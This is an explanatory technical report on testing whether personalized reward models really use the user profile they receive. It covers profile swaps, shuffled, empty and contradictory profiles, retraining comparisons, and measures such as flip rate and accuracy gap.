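# Profile-swap, shuffling and corruption tests: checking whether a reward model uses the user profile it is given

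## What does it mean for a reward model to ignore a user profile?

A reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a score, which should be higher the more people would like the response. Developers of large language models use reward models as stand-ins for human judges. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), they collect people's choices between responses, fit the reward model to those choices, and then adjust the language model until its responses score well. The reward model's errors in predicting what people want therefore tend to carry over into the language model's behaviour.

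The choices come in pairs. An annotator reads a prompt x and two responses, A and B, and picks the better one. Most reward models turn scores into predictions about such picks with a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here r is the score and σ is the logistic function, σ(m) = 1 / (1 + e^(−m)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The margin is the score of one response minus the score of the other. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50 percent, a margin of 1 gives 73 percent and a margin of 3 gives 95 percent. Adding ten points to both scores doesn't change the margin, so the probability stays the same.

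In training, the loss for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model assigns to the response the annotator chose, so the loss falls as that probability rises. After training, developers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the model scores the chosen response higher.

The formula has no term for the person choosing. Suppose one user prefers a formal answer to a casual one and another user prefers the reverse. In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) point out that a single reward function averages such preferences and gives both answers nearly equal scores, which serves neither user. Such conflicts are common. In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) give the example of a medical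 question, where the better answer may depend on whether a doctor is asking.

The obvious fix is to add the user profile u, which is any information the model gets about the user, as an input. The score for a response y becomes r(x, y, u), and the margin becomes r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u). The rest of the formula stays the same. Giving the model the profile so that its scores can depend on the user is called conditioning.

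### The forms a profile takes

The simplest way to give a reward model a user profile is to include it as text in the prompt. *P-GenRM* (2026) uses a template that holds the user's request, the candidate responses and examples of the user's past choices. It instructs the model to infer the user's criteria from those examples and then score each new response from 1 to 10 on each criterion. Other systems condense the history first. *Learning Pluralistic User Preferences through Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuned Summaries* (Nam, Wan and colleagues, 2025) conditions the reward model on a short written summary of the user. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) similarly uses a persona, a description of the user that a language model writes from past interactions.

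A system message is text that comes before the user's instruction and governs how the model should treat it. In *Aligning to Thousands of Preferences via System Message Generalization*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2024) trained a reward model, JANUS RM 7B, with the user's values in the system message. In one of their examples, the instruction is to write a Python function that reports which of two strings is longer. The system message describes a Python mentor who presents several ways to tackle a problem and whose audience understands basic programming. Their template puts the system message directly before the instruction, so it differs little from ordinary prompt text.

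Some reward models are given no description of the user and instead infer a vector, a list of numbers that represents the user, from the user's past choices. *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kim and Kim, 2026) describes one such method, Variational Preference Learning (VPL). In VPL, an encoder network takes a set of the user's earlier response pairs, with the chosen and rejected responses marked, and produces a probability distribution over vectors. A decoder network then takes a vector from that distribution, together with the prompt and a response, and returns the score. One of the paper's datasets, *Pets*, has two types of user who both like birds best and rabbits least but disagree about dogs and cats. A user who chose the dog over the cat in earlier pairs should get a different vector from a user who chose the cat.

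Per-user weights are the most transparent form. The model learns a small set of reward functions that all users share, and gives each user a list of numbers that set how much each function counts. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) studies one such method, Low-Rank Reward Modeling (LoRe), in which the weights are never negative and add up to 1.

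In an invented example, one shared function scores conciseness and another scores formality. Response A gets 3 for conciseness and 1 for formality, and response B gets 1 and 2. For a user who weights conciseness at 0.8 and formality at 0.2, A totals 2.6 and B totals 1.2, a margin of 1.4 in favour of A. With the weights reversed, the totals are 1.4 and 1.8, so the margin is −0.4 and B ranks above A.

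### What counts as ignoring

A reward model ignores the profile on a given prompt and pair of responses if its preference between them is the same whichever profile it receives. In symbols, for any two profiles u and u′:

r(x, A, u) − r(x, B, u) = r(x, A, u′) − r(x, B, u′)

The definition concerns the margin between two responses' scores, so the individual scores may change with the profile. A model that adds two points to every response whenever the profile belongs to a teacher still ignores the profile in this sense, because the addition never changes how it ranks two responses. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, its predictions are the same for teachers as for everyone else.

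A model can also ignore the profile in a weaker sense, where the profile changes the size of the margin but never its sign. For example, suppose a model has only one shared reward function and every user's weight on it is positive. A user with weight 2 has margins twice as large as a user with weight 1, but both get the same choices on every pair. In LoRe, each user's weights must add up to 1, so with a single function every user has a weight of 1 and the model necessarily ignores the user.

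A reward model can also ignore a profile only some of the time. Pitis and colleagues gave models extra context about what a good response should be like, and were surprised that the models sometimes made the same prediction they would have made without it. On other prompts, the same models used context.

Several other failures produce similar symptoms but need different repairs. In one, the model reads the profile but misapplies it. *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas* (2026) reports an experiment in which three reward models scored one fixed response to each of 127 questions under seven user conditions. The user label accounted for 7 to 30 percent of the variance in each model's scores. But the label for a distressed and vulnerable user raised scores the most in one model and lowered them the most in another. If such users have any common view of these responses, at least one of the models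 adjusts its scores in the wrong direction. The experiment scored single responses, so it doesn't show how far the labels would have changed a choice between two.

Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized RewardBench*, found that general-purpose reward models became less accurate when users' past questions were added to their input. This is closer to misapplying the profile than to ignoring it, since a model whose choices ignored the profile would have scored exactly as before. The drop does not prove that the models took in the content of those histories, because any extra text might have had the same effect.

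A reward model can also use the topic of a profile but ignore the user's taste. Suppose a user grows orchids and likes short answers, and the model favors whichever response mentions plants. The model does respond to this profile, and its choices may change if a footballer's profile replaces it. But it would treat another orchid grower who loves long answers exactly like the first.

Finally, the profile may carry no useful information. If it records only that the user joined in March, even a perfect model would make the same choices with it as without it, just like a model that ignores the profile. Eldagla and colleagues make the related point that when per-user terms add nothing on real data, that result alone does not show whether the users don't differ or the method failed to find their differences.

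### Why training lets it happen

The loss has no term for using the profile, so it falls whenever the model assigns higher probability to people's choices, whether or not the model used the profile. Most pairs are easier to predict without it, because users largely agree that correct answers are better than wrong ones and clear answers are better than muddled ones, and a model can learn this from the response text alone.

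Suppose users compare 100 pairs of responses. They all agree on 80 of the pairs and split evenly on each of the other 20. A reward model that ignores profiles can get the 80 agreed pairs right for everyone. On each disputed pair it has to give every user the same answer, which is right for half of them, so it averages 10 correct out of 20. Its pairwise accuracy is therefore 90 percent. A model that used the profiles perfectly would reach 100 percent, so only ten percentage points depend on knowing who the user is.

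The loss follows the same pattern. Before training, when every margin is zero, the loss is 0.693 per pair (the natural logarithm of 2). The blind model can bring the loss close to zero on the agreed pairs but can do no better than 0.693 on the disputed ones, so its average loss can fall to about 0.139. This means that four fifths of the possible reduction in loss is available without using the profile. The remaining fifth is also harder to get, because the model has to infer from a description or a few past choices which response the user prefers in each disputed pair.

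Kim and Kim give essentially this explanation for a failure they observed in VPL, where the learned vectors stopped carrying any information about the user. They say the prompt and response already give the decoder enough to lower its loss. In one such run, accuracy was 62.04 percent, compared with 62.25 percent for a model with no user input. A developer who believed the model was personalized could not have detected the failure from the 62.04 percent alone.

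A blind model's accuracy depends heavily on the mix of pairs in the test. The four animals in the *Pets* data form six pairs, and the two types of user disagree on only one of them, dog against cat. If all six pairs came up equally often and the two types of user were equally common, a blind model could reach about 92 percent. In Kim and Kim's experiments, a model without user input reached only 57 to 61 percent on this dataset, presumably because the disputed pair made up much more than a sixth of the test.

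Real annotators agree less than the invented ones. Pitis and colleagues cite agreement rates as low as about 65 percent. Some of that disagreement comes from hasty or inconsistent choices that no profile could predict, so not all of the remaining 35 percent is room for personalization. Even when researchers build pairs around individual preferences, general standards of quality still affect which response is preferred. Ma and colleagues report that strong reward models reach 70 to 75 percent on their benchmark with no profile.

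Data can be constructed so that a reward model can't predict the preferred response from the response text alone. Pitis and colleagues generated a dataset in which each pair of responses appears under two contexts that reverse the preference. The models they tested without the context scored close to 50 percent. The training pairs for JANUS RM 7B are similar, since a language model wrote each rejected response for a different system message on the same instruction. Both datasets are synthetic, and data from real users seldom includes a matching user who chose the opposite response.

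### Changing only the profile

A reward model can therefore have high accuracy even if it ignores the user completely. A more direct check is to keep the prompt and both responses fixed, change the profile, and compare the margins. In the example with conciseness and formality, the margin is 1.4 with the first user's weights and −0.4 with the second's. A model that ignored its users would return 1.4 both times. *UXBench Pro* (2026) applies this idea to an evaluator that compares responses to a user, keeping the responses the same while showing the evaluator no profile, the user's true profile or a scrambled one.

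If only the profile changes, any change in the margin between the two responses' scores must come from the profile, provided that the model always returns the same scores for the same input. Models that write out their reasoning before scoring may not, in which case the tester has to repeat each run to see how much the margin varies when the input stays the same. A single margin change caused by the profile shows that the model does not ignore the profile on that pair. An unchanged margin is weaker evidence that it does, because the two users may want the same thing, so the choice of replacement profile matters a great deal.

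## What can the profile be replaced with, and what does each replacement test?

A night-shift nurse asks how to keep basil alive on a windowsill. Response A says in two sentences to put the pot in the sunniest window and water it when the top of the soil feels dry. Response B takes 300 words and also explains drainage, pruning and why the leaves turn bitter after flowering. The nurse prefers A, but suppose most users who ask such questions prefer B. A reward model with no information about the person should then lean towards B.

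The table shows the nurse's own profile, possible replacements for it, and the response that a model using the profile well should prefer in each case. The prompt and both responses stay the same throughout.

| Profile | Text the model receives | Response it should prefer |
|---|---|---|
| Own profile | Night-shift nurse. Reads on her phone. Likes short answers without background. | A |
| Another user's | Retired engineer. Reads on a desktop. Likes long answers with the reasons explained. | B |
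| Another user's, same taste | Delivery driver. Reads on his phone. Likes short answers he can act on. | A |
| Irrelevant text | The museum opens at nine. Tickets cost six euros. Small children enter free. | B, as for any unknown user |
| Deleted text | (nothing) | B, as for any unknown user |
| "Unknown" fields | Occupation: unknown. Device: unknown. Preferred answers: unknown. | B, as for any unknown user |
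| Generic sentence | This person uses an AI assistant and wants a helpful answer. | B, as for any unknown user |
| Shuffled sentences | Likes short answers without background. Reads on her phone. Night-shift nurse. | A |
| Shuffled words | Answers her without nurse. Background on phone short. Likes night-shift reads. | Unclear, since "short" survives |
| Fields from several users | Night-shift nurse. Reads on a desktop. Likes long answers with the reasons explained. | B |
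| Contradictory | Night-shift nurse. Reads on her phone. Likes long answers with background. | B |

A model that ignores profiles would score the same response higher in every row, probably B, since B suits most users. If most users preferred A instead, a model that uses profiles would still score A higher without the nurse's profile, and the tester could see the effect of deleting it only as a smaller gap between the two scores.

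### Another user's profile

Randomly shuffling profiles across a whole test set gives, on average, one user their own profile back, however many users there are. With ten users, that leaves a tenth of them unswapped and makes the measured gap too small. A derangement, which is a shuffle in which nobody keeps their own profile, avoids this. To make one, the tester can put the users in random order and give each of them the next user's profile, with the last user getting the first user's.

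In a derangement, each replacement is a real profile with the usual length, format and style. If all users contribute equally many response pairs, every profile also appears as often as before. The swap breaks the link between the profile and the user's choices, so it tests whether the model's accuracy depends on having the right user's profile or just any profile. It also breaks the link between the profile and the prompt, so some testers use a matched donor, whose profile is similar in topic to the user's own.

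The same procedure works for learned vectors and per-user weights, which have no words to scramble or contradict. The tester scores the nurse's pairs with the engineer's vector.

Different users can have identical profiles, and swapping identical profiles changes nothing. *UXBench Pro* describes each user by seven facets, such as age group and type of region, with three to five categories each. Two working-age city dwellers with similar habits could easily get the same description. Testers should therefore check that the profiles differ as well as the users.

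The idea comes from Leo Breiman, who introduced permutation importance in 2001 for random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, give the general form. For a trained model f, inputs x and correct outputs y, the importance of feature j is

VIⱼ = Σᵢ [L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ with feature j shuffled)) − L(yᵢ, f(xᵢ))]

Here L is the loss on one example, and shuffling replaces feature j's value with the value from another example. The importance of feature j is the extra loss this causes. A profile swap treats the whole profile as one feature.

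*Not Your Diary, Just Your Topic* (Romanova, Kiselev and colleagues, 2026) used a derangement, a shuffle in which no user keeps their own profile, to test a model that sorts news articles into 15 categories with the help of each user's earlier articles. The model is a classifier built on a language model, not a reward model, but testers can replace a reward model's profiles in the same ways. The study used the same derangement for all its training runs, which makes the runs comparable but gives each user only one random donor. Repeating the test with several derangements would average out lucky and unlucky pairings.

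### Irrelevant text and empty profiles

Adding a profile makes the input longer, and the extra length alone might change a model's scores. Replacing the profile with text of the same length that contains nothing about the user, like the museum notice in the table, tests for this. If the replacement changes the scores as much as the real profile does, the effect probably isn't personalization. This control would help interpret the result of Ma and colleagues, whose reward models became less accurate when they received users' past questions.

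An unrelated person's profile resembles the real one more closely, since it also preserves the format. *BehaviorBench* (2026), a benchmark for predicting people's decisions from their past behaviour, compares a profile based on the user's own history with an unrelated one and with no added profile. The comparison is meant to separate the benefit of a relevant profile from the effect of more text.

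An empty profile tests whether the trained model does better with the user's information than without it. Accuracy with an empty profile can be well above 50 percent and still improve a lot when a profile is added. On the benchmark of Ma and colleagues, strong reward models with no profile reached 70 to 75 percent, while a model given each user's true criteria reached about 98 to 99 percent.

There are several ways to empty a profile, and they differ in what they leave behind:

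- Deleting the text removes the content but also shortens the input and may leave a heading with nothing under it.
- Filling the fields with "unknown" keeps the layout. In *UXBench Pro*, however, only five of the seven facets have an "unknown" category. The benchmark also leaves out sessions whose profiles are entirely unknown, so a fully blank profile would look unlike any of its test cases.
- A generic sentence keeps some text about a person but may carry a preference of its own. "Wants a helpful answer" could push a model towards longer responses.
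- Masking attention blocks the connections through which the model takes in the profile. Romanova and colleagues masked every article in a user's history while the model could still read the article it had to classify.

These versions can differ enough to justify running more than one. *Data-Driven Persona-Conditioned Agents for A/B Test Simulation* (2026), which uses language models to imitate shoppers, has one baseline with the same generic shopper persona for every test and another with no persona. Comparing the two shows the effect of merely including a persona.

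When the profile is a learned vector, the average of all users' vectors is a natural empty profile. In a method like LoRe, the weights must add up to 1, so the tester can use equal or average weights but can't set them all to zero.

### Scrambled and contradictory profiles

Scrambling a profile rearranges its text, and how much meaning is lost depends on the size of the pieces being shuffled. Shuffling the nurse's three sentences loses almost none, so a model that uses the profile should still prefer A by the same margin. A large change in the margin would suggest that the model is oddly sensitive to sentence order.

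Shuffling the profile's words keeps its length and vocabulary but breaks its grammar. This tests whether the model uses the profile's meaning or only individual words. The nurse's profile is a poor choice for this test because "short" points to A wherever it appears. "Prefers short answers to long ones" is a better choice because reordering its words can reverse its meaning, as in "prefers long answers to short ones".

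A tester can also move values between the fields of one profile, which produces nonsense such as "Occupation: phone", or take each field from a different user. The second method keeps every value valid and each field's overall distribution intact but breaks the combinations, so it tests whether the model depends on the fields coming from the same person. It can also produce implausible profiles, such as a retired teenager.

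Replacing only a small part of the profile may not reveal that a model depends on it. Romanova and colleagues gave their classifier histories of six articles. Replacing one or two articles with another user's changed accuracy by at most 0.52 percentage points, while replacing all six with a random user's lowered it by 10.1 points.

A contradictory profile keeps the length, format and topic but reverses the preference, to test whether the model follows the direction of a stated preference. In the table, it differs from the nurse's own profile only in its last sentence. The model should favor B as strongly as it would for a real user who likes long answers, which is a more specific prediction than the drift back to the average preference expected with an empty profile. *UXBench Pro* reports that reversing all seven facets changed its reward model's accuracy by 7.26 percentage points, while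 a meaningless placebo changed it by 0.1.

### Removing the profile at test time or in training

All of these replacements change the input to a trained model, so they measure how much that model's predictions depend on the profile. A developer deciding whether to collect profiles at all needs to know how much they improve predictions, which requires a comparison with a no-profile model, one trained and run without them.

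Romanova and colleagues tested both masking users' histories in a trained classifier and training one without histories. With users' own histories, the classifier was 79.4 percent accurate. Masking them lowered accuracy to 74.5 percent, a drop of 4.8 points before rounding. A model trained without histories, which had not learned to rely on them, reached 77.1 percent, so the histories added only 2.3 points. The model trained with histories was least accurate when given a random user's history, at 69.2 percent.

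The same system thus yields a gap of 10.1, 4.8 or 2.3 points, depending on the comparison. All three figures are correct, but only the 2.3-point gap measures what a developer gains by using histories.

The gaps can differ because the profile often repeats information available elsewhere. Suppose the nurse tends to begin her prompts with "quick question". A model trained with profiles can learn her taste from the profile and rely little on that phrase, so deleting the profile makes it less accurate. A model trained without profiles has to learn what the phrase implies, and may end up nearly as accurate as the first model was with the profile. Hooker and Mentch found a similar pattern when they predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 features. Temperature looked important when they shuffled it in a trained model, but quite unimportant when they shuffled it and retrained the model, presumably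 because other features, such as the season, could largely replace it.

The no-profile model has a precedent in research on reading comprehension. In 2018, Divyansh Kaushik and Zachary Lipton trained question-answering models on only the question or only the passage, to find out how much of a benchmark the models could solve with part of the input missing. Romanova and colleagues cite that work as the rationale for their comparison.

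A developer can also retrain with shuffled profiles instead of none. Hooker and Mentch favor this because the two models then have inputs of the same size, which makes them easier to compare statistically. However, if the nurse always gets the engineer's profile during training, the model can learn to associate that profile with the nurse's preference for short answers, so the wrong profile still identifies the user.

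Romanova and colleagues found a result consistent with this. They trained a model with each user's history replaced by that of a fixed donor with a similar history. It reached 78.9 percent accuracy, almost as good as the model trained with the right histories. When they gave users their own histories back, accuracy fell to 76.1 percent. The experiment can't show whether the model had memorized which history went with which user or had learned from the donors' content. Drawing a new donor for every training example would keep the model from identifying users by their assigned histories, and testing on unseen users would show how much its accuracy depended on doing so.

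Control tasks, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang designed in 2019, are also meant to detect this kind of memorization. Hewitt and Liang studied probes, small models that predict a property such as a word's part of speech from a language model's internal vectors. In a control task, the probe has to predict labels that were randomly assigned to words. A probe that does well on those labels must have memorized them, so its success on the real property is weaker evidence that the vectors contained that property.

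Retraining takes more compute than changing an input, and it adds noise. When Romanova and colleagues repeated one training run with the same settings and random seed, accuracy fell from 74.5 to 73.5 percent. It therefore takes several runs to establish a difference of a point or two between separately trained models.

### Profiles unlike any in training

The main objection to replacing the profile at test time is that the replacement may be unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If every training example included a profile, accuracy may drop on an input without one because the model was never trained on such inputs.

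Hooker and Mentch argue against permutation importance because it can test a model on unrealistic combinations of features. If a dataset includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling pregnancy produces pregnant men. The training data contains no such people, so the model has to extrapolate, and its errors inflate the apparent importance of pregnancy. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) calls such cases "impossible data" and adds the examples of retired children and people who finished high school before they were born.

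Hooker and Mentch demonstrated the problem with simulated data, where the output was a weighted sum of ten features plus a little noise. Five features had a weight of 1, so they should have ranked as equally important, but two of them were strongly correlated. When Hooker and Mentch measured importance by shuffling features in trained random forests and neural networks, the correlated pair ranked above the other three, and often above a feature with a weight of 1.2. Linear models ranked everything correctly. The error requires both correlated features and a flexible model, whose predictions can be unreliable where it has no data.

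Personalized reward models meet both conditions. They are flexible, and profiles are related to prompts. For example, nurses ask about dosages more often than engineers do. A random swap may pair a question about hospital rotas with a schoolchild's profile. A large language model may handle such mismatches better than a small random forest because it has trained on far more varied data, but a tester can't assume that it will.

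In an extreme case, Romanova and colleagues gave users' histories to the model they had trained without any. In the run they tried, every output was an invalid answer made of several category names joined together. Counting these outputs as errors would have made histories look very harmful, when the model had failed because it had never learned to handle them.

Unfamiliar input can also hide dependence. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) found this in *Poolwise*, where they tested reward models by replacing prompts rather than profiles. They scored each response under its own prompt and under four other prompts chosen at random, then measured how far the score fell, in standard deviations of the original scores. They call this fall a margin, although it compares one response under different prompts, not two responses under the same prompt.

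Replacing the right prompt with a wrong one lowered the score from the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B by 3.16 standard deviations, so the model clearly distinguished the two. When the marker that ends the formatted text was removed, the drop shrank to 0.51. Removing the start marker made no difference. In four of the five main models that use an end marker, removing it shrank the drop by between 1.4 and 3.0 standard deviations. This is probably because reward models of this type often compute the score at the last position in the text, which would normally have held the end marker in training.

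A tester could make the same mistake with profiles. If the script that inserts them leaves out the end marker, the model may barely distinguish the nurse's profile from the engineer's, even though it would tell them apart if they were formatted correctly.

Profile tests compare the margin between two responses' scores, which gives some protection against the effects of an unusual replacement profile, because a shift common to both scores cancels out. This doesn't help when the unusual profile affects one response's score more than the other's, or when it weakens the model's use of the whole input.

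### Making replacements easier to interpret

The most direct remedy is to familiarize the model with an empty profile during training. Developers can replace the profile with a fixed placeholder in a random share of the training examples. The model then learns to fall back on average preferences when it is given the placeholder, and the tester can use the same text later. The model has had no such training on a generic sentence that the tester invents afterwards. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski acknowledge that their own generic prompts, such as "Please respond.", may have been unusual input for the models.

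Matching the replacement's length to the original's removes another difference between them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski repeated their test with wrong prompts whose word counts were within 10 percent of the original's. The results differed from those for random prompts by at most 0.03 standard deviations in the seven models they compared, so length explained almost none of the effect. Length may matter more for profiles, particularly when a long history is replaced with no text at all.

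Another useful control is a change that shouldn't matter, such as rewording the user's own profile. When Modrzejewski and Radzikowski reworded prompts, scores moved up or down by 0.12 to 0.23 standard deviations on average, while random wrong prompts lowered them by 1.09 to 3.65. If rewording a profile moves a reward model's margins nearly as much as swapping in another user's profile, the tester has little reason to attribute the swap's effect to the difference between the users.

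Testers can make swaps more plausible by choosing donors who might have written the same prompt. This follows Hooker and Mentch's advice to draw a feature's new value from those that fit the other features. For models that write out their judgments, testers should also count malformed outputs separately. Romanova and colleagues did this and found that at least 99.5 percent of outputs were valid under every replacement in their main test, so malformed outputs can't explain the drops there.

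Using several replacements together helps explain why accuracy falls. The unfamiliarity of the replacement text is an unlikely cause if accuracy stays high with a reworded profile, falls to a no-profile model's level when a familiar placeholder replaces the profile, and falls further with the profiles of users who want the opposite. Unfamiliarity is the better explanation if every replacement, including the reworded profile, lowers accuracy by about the same amount.

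An empty profile is worth testing even when the tester cares mainly about swaps. *Less Is Personal* (Liu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for choosing which of a user's records to show a text-generating model. The method scores a record higher if it helps more than a similar record from another user, but only when the user's whole profile beats an empty one. Without that condition, a harmful profile could score well because the replacements were even worse. A reward model might be 70 percent accurate with users' own profiles, 65 percent with other people's and 72 percent with none. The five-point gap between own and swapped profiles would look like successful personalization, although leaving the profiles out would serve users better.

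## Which measurements show that the profile changed the model's choice?

A profile swap can change both answers' scores substantially without changing the model's preference between them. Suppose a tester replaces the night-shift nurse's profile with the engineer's, and the score of the short answer about basil drops from 7.0 to 5.0 while the long answer's drops from 5.5 to 3.5. The short answer leads by 1.5 points with either profile, so under the Bradley-Terry formula, the predicted chance of preferring it is 82 percent for both the nurse and the engineer.

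### The part of the score that can change a choice

It helps to write the score as a sum of three terms:

r(x, y, u) = g(x, y) + h(x, u) + k(x, y, u)

The term g depends on the prompt and the response and is the same for every user. The term h depends on the prompt and the profile and is the same for every response. The term k is the rest, and reflects how well this particular response suits this particular user. In the margin between A and B, h cancels:

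margin = [g(x, A) − g(x, B)] + [k(x, A, u) − k(x, B, u)]

Since g doesn't involve the profile, only k can change a preference when the profile changes. In the basil example, h fell by two points and k stayed the same.

This three-term split is original to this report, but published work supports parts of it. *PerSPL* (Xu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) points out that adding any offset that depends only on the prompt and the user leaves the predicted probability and the training loss unchanged. Training on pairs therefore does not constrain h, so a large change in h may be accidental. Pitis and colleagues compare margins instead of scores for the same reason.

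Offsets matter when someone compares scores across prompts. In an example from Xu and colleagues, the chosen and rejected responses score 101 and 100 on one prompt, and 1 and 0 on another. The model ranks both pairs correctly. But a developer who kept every response scoring above 50 would keep the rejected response to the first prompt and discard the chosen response to the second.

*Personalizing Text-to-Image Generation to Individual Taste* (2026), which predicts how individuals rate images, notes that some users rate harshly or generously across the board. A profile that revealed this offset would make predicted ratings more accurate without improving the prediction of any choice.

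To estimate g, a tester can average over many profiles. If the margin on the basil pair averages −0.5 over a hundred profiles and is 1.5 with the nurse's, then g contributes −0.5 and her profile contributes 2.0. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, did something similar with a model that scores products for a shopper. They split each score into the product's average over 4,000 sampled purchase histories and a remainder specific to the shopper. (The remainder still includes h, because they averaged over shoppers but not over products.)

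The scores then served as the reward for training a language model to recommend beauty products. When the scoring model ranked the catalog directly, 3,407 different products came first for at least one shopper, so its rankings depended on the shopper. But the language model trained on its scores put only 837 products first, down from 1,317 before that training. It put 32 products first when trained on only the average part of the scores, and 1,830 when trained on only the remainder. A reward model could likewise pass a profile test and still teach a language model mostly what all users have in common.

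### Four ways to measure a change

The margin is the score of the response the user chose minus the score of the one they rejected, so a positive margin means a correct prediction. Let m be the margin with the user's own profile and m′ the margin with the replacement profile.

| Measure | Calculation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Change in margin | Average size of m − m′, ignoring its sign | Whether any choice changed |
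| Flip rate | Share of pairs on which m and m′ have opposite signs | Changes too small to reverse a choice, and whether flips help or hurt |
| Accuracy gap | Share of pairs with m above 0, minus share with m′ above 0 | Flips that cancel out |
| Change in log-likelihood | Average of log σ(m) − log σ(m′) | Whether any choice changed, and gains that offset losses |

If one pair's margin falls from 3.0 to 1.0 and another's falls from 0.2 to −0.2, the first change is five times as large, but only the second flips the model's choice. The log-likelihood falls by similar amounts for the two pairs, 0.26 and 0.20. *DynaCF* (2026), which tests reward models by editing the style of responses, adds a weighted flip rate to the average change in margin. For a profile test, it's clearer to report the two separately.

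Margins also have no natural unit. Doubling every score doubles the change in margin without changing any choice, so a change of 0.4 means little until the tester compares it with the model's typical margin. The standard deviation of the individual scores is a poor basis for comparison because it includes the arbitrary offsets between prompts.

The flip rate is the most direct measure of whether choices changed. *Using Context Is Not Enough* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) applies it to reward models whose profiles consist of four earlier response pairs, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The test swaps the "chosen" and "rejected" labels in some of these pairs and measures the share of initially correct predictions that change. Models that received the pairs as text had an average flip rate of 14.05 percent. The paper's own method, which uses the past choices to adjust a small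 part of the model's weights, reached 77.81 percent.

The text-based models looked much more responsive on other measures. On one dataset, including the past pairs raised a model's accuracy on its training data from 48.44 to 97.06 percent, yet its flip rate was only 6.83 percent. The model relied heavily on the past pairs while making almost no use of which responses the user had liked. Wang and colleagues suspect that these models rely on shortcuts, such as which questions the user asked before.

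A model can use the profile correctly and still have a flip rate below 100 percent. Wang and colleagues prove, for a simplified version of their method with a single transformer block, that reversing every past choice exactly reverses the profile's effect on the margin. Suppose the margin is 3 before the model adapts to the user, and the user's past choices add 1. If those choices are reversed, they subtract 1 instead, so the margin falls from 4 to 2. Because the margin is still positive, the preferred response stays the same.

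The accuracy gap can understate how many choices a profile swap changed, because flips from right to wrong and flips from wrong to right cancel out. Suppose that 12 of 100 pairs flip from right to wrong and 10 flip from wrong to right. Accuracy falls by only 2 points, although 22 percent of the choices changed. The flip rate counts both kinds of flip, so the accuracy gap can never be larger than it. The flip rate also depends on which pairs are included. If the model was right on 70 pairs before the swap, the flip rate among those pairs is 12 out of 70, or 17 percent.

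Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out in win rates. In *UXBench Pro*, an evaluator without the user's profile preferred responses written without that profile in 62.5 percent of comparisons, and an evaluator with the true profile did so in 54.8 percent. At least 7.7 percent of the individual verdicts must have changed, but the share could be much higher.

The test also needs a rule for ties. *UXBench Pro* counts them as errors, and Ma and colleagues count a pair as correct only if the chosen response scores strictly higher. Ties are common when a model gives whole-number scores from 1 to 10. Under either rule, if a profile swap lowers the chosen response's score from 8 to 7 and the other response stays at 7, accuracy falls even though the model doesn't prefer the other response.

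Some models also change their choices when the profile stays the same. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) studied language-model judges, which compare two responses shown together, rather than reward models. Reversing the order of the responses changed the winner in 55.4 percent of pairs. Choosing at random would have changed it in 50 percent, but the judges tended to pick whichever response came first.

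A reward model that scores each response separately isn't affected by the order of the responses, but its choices can still vary between runs if it samples its reasoning. If it makes its usual choice on each pair 90 percent of the time, two runs with the same profile will disagree on 18 percent of pairs. A flip rate of 22 percent after a profile swap would then be only 4 percentage points above the rate from random variation alone.

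The change in log-likelihood reflects shifts in confidence, even when every choice stays the same. It is also sensitive to extreme cases. One pair whose margin goes from 4 to −4 lowers the total log-likelihood as much as 20 pairs whose margins go from 0.2 to −0.2, though it is only one flip.

### The largest gap a swap can produce

What an accuracy gap of 5 points means depends on how often the users disagree. The following limit is an original derivation, not a published result. Let d be the share of pairs on which the user and the donor prefer different responses. With the user's own profile, a perfect model is right on every pair. With the donor's profile, it always picks the response the donor prefers, which is right for the user only where the two agree. Its accuracy therefore falls from 1 to 1 − d, a gap of d.

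A 5-point gap is close to the maximum if the user and the donor disagree on 6 percent of pairs, but a tenth of the maximum if they disagree on half.

The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how well an imperfect model uses profiles. Suppose that on conflict pairs, the model correctly predicts the choice of whoever's profile it receives a share a of the time, and that swaps don't affect its accuracy on the other pairs. Its accuracy for the user on conflict pairs then goes from a to 1 − a, and the gap over all pairs is

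gap = d × (2a − 1)

For a 5-point gap, a is about 0.92 when d is 0.06, but only 0.55 when d is 0.5. The model with the larger d does only slightly better than chance on the pairs where the profile matters.

A gap larger than d is a warning sign, because it means the swap also made the model less accurate on pairs where the two users agree. A difference in taste can't explain that drop, but an unfamiliar combination of profile and prompt might.

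Published disagreement figures often measure something other than d, the rate at which two randomly chosen users disagree. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (2025) calls a pair controversial if any user's preference differs from the others', and highly controversial if at least 30 percent of users differ from the majority. If one of ten users dissents, the pair counts as controversial, but two users picked at random disagree on it only 20 percent of the time. Using the share of controversial pairs as d would overstate d and make the model look worse at using profiles than it is.

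Careless choices cause a similar error. Suppose two users' tastes differ on 6 percent of pairs, and each user accidentally picks the wrong response 10 percent of the time. Their recorded choices will differ on about 22 percent of pairs. A model that predicted both users' tastes perfectly would still show a gap of only 4.8 points, because no profile can predict the accidents. *When Personalization Meets Reality* similarly treats the consistency of users' own choices and the performance of a model without personalization as the two limits on how much personalization can help.

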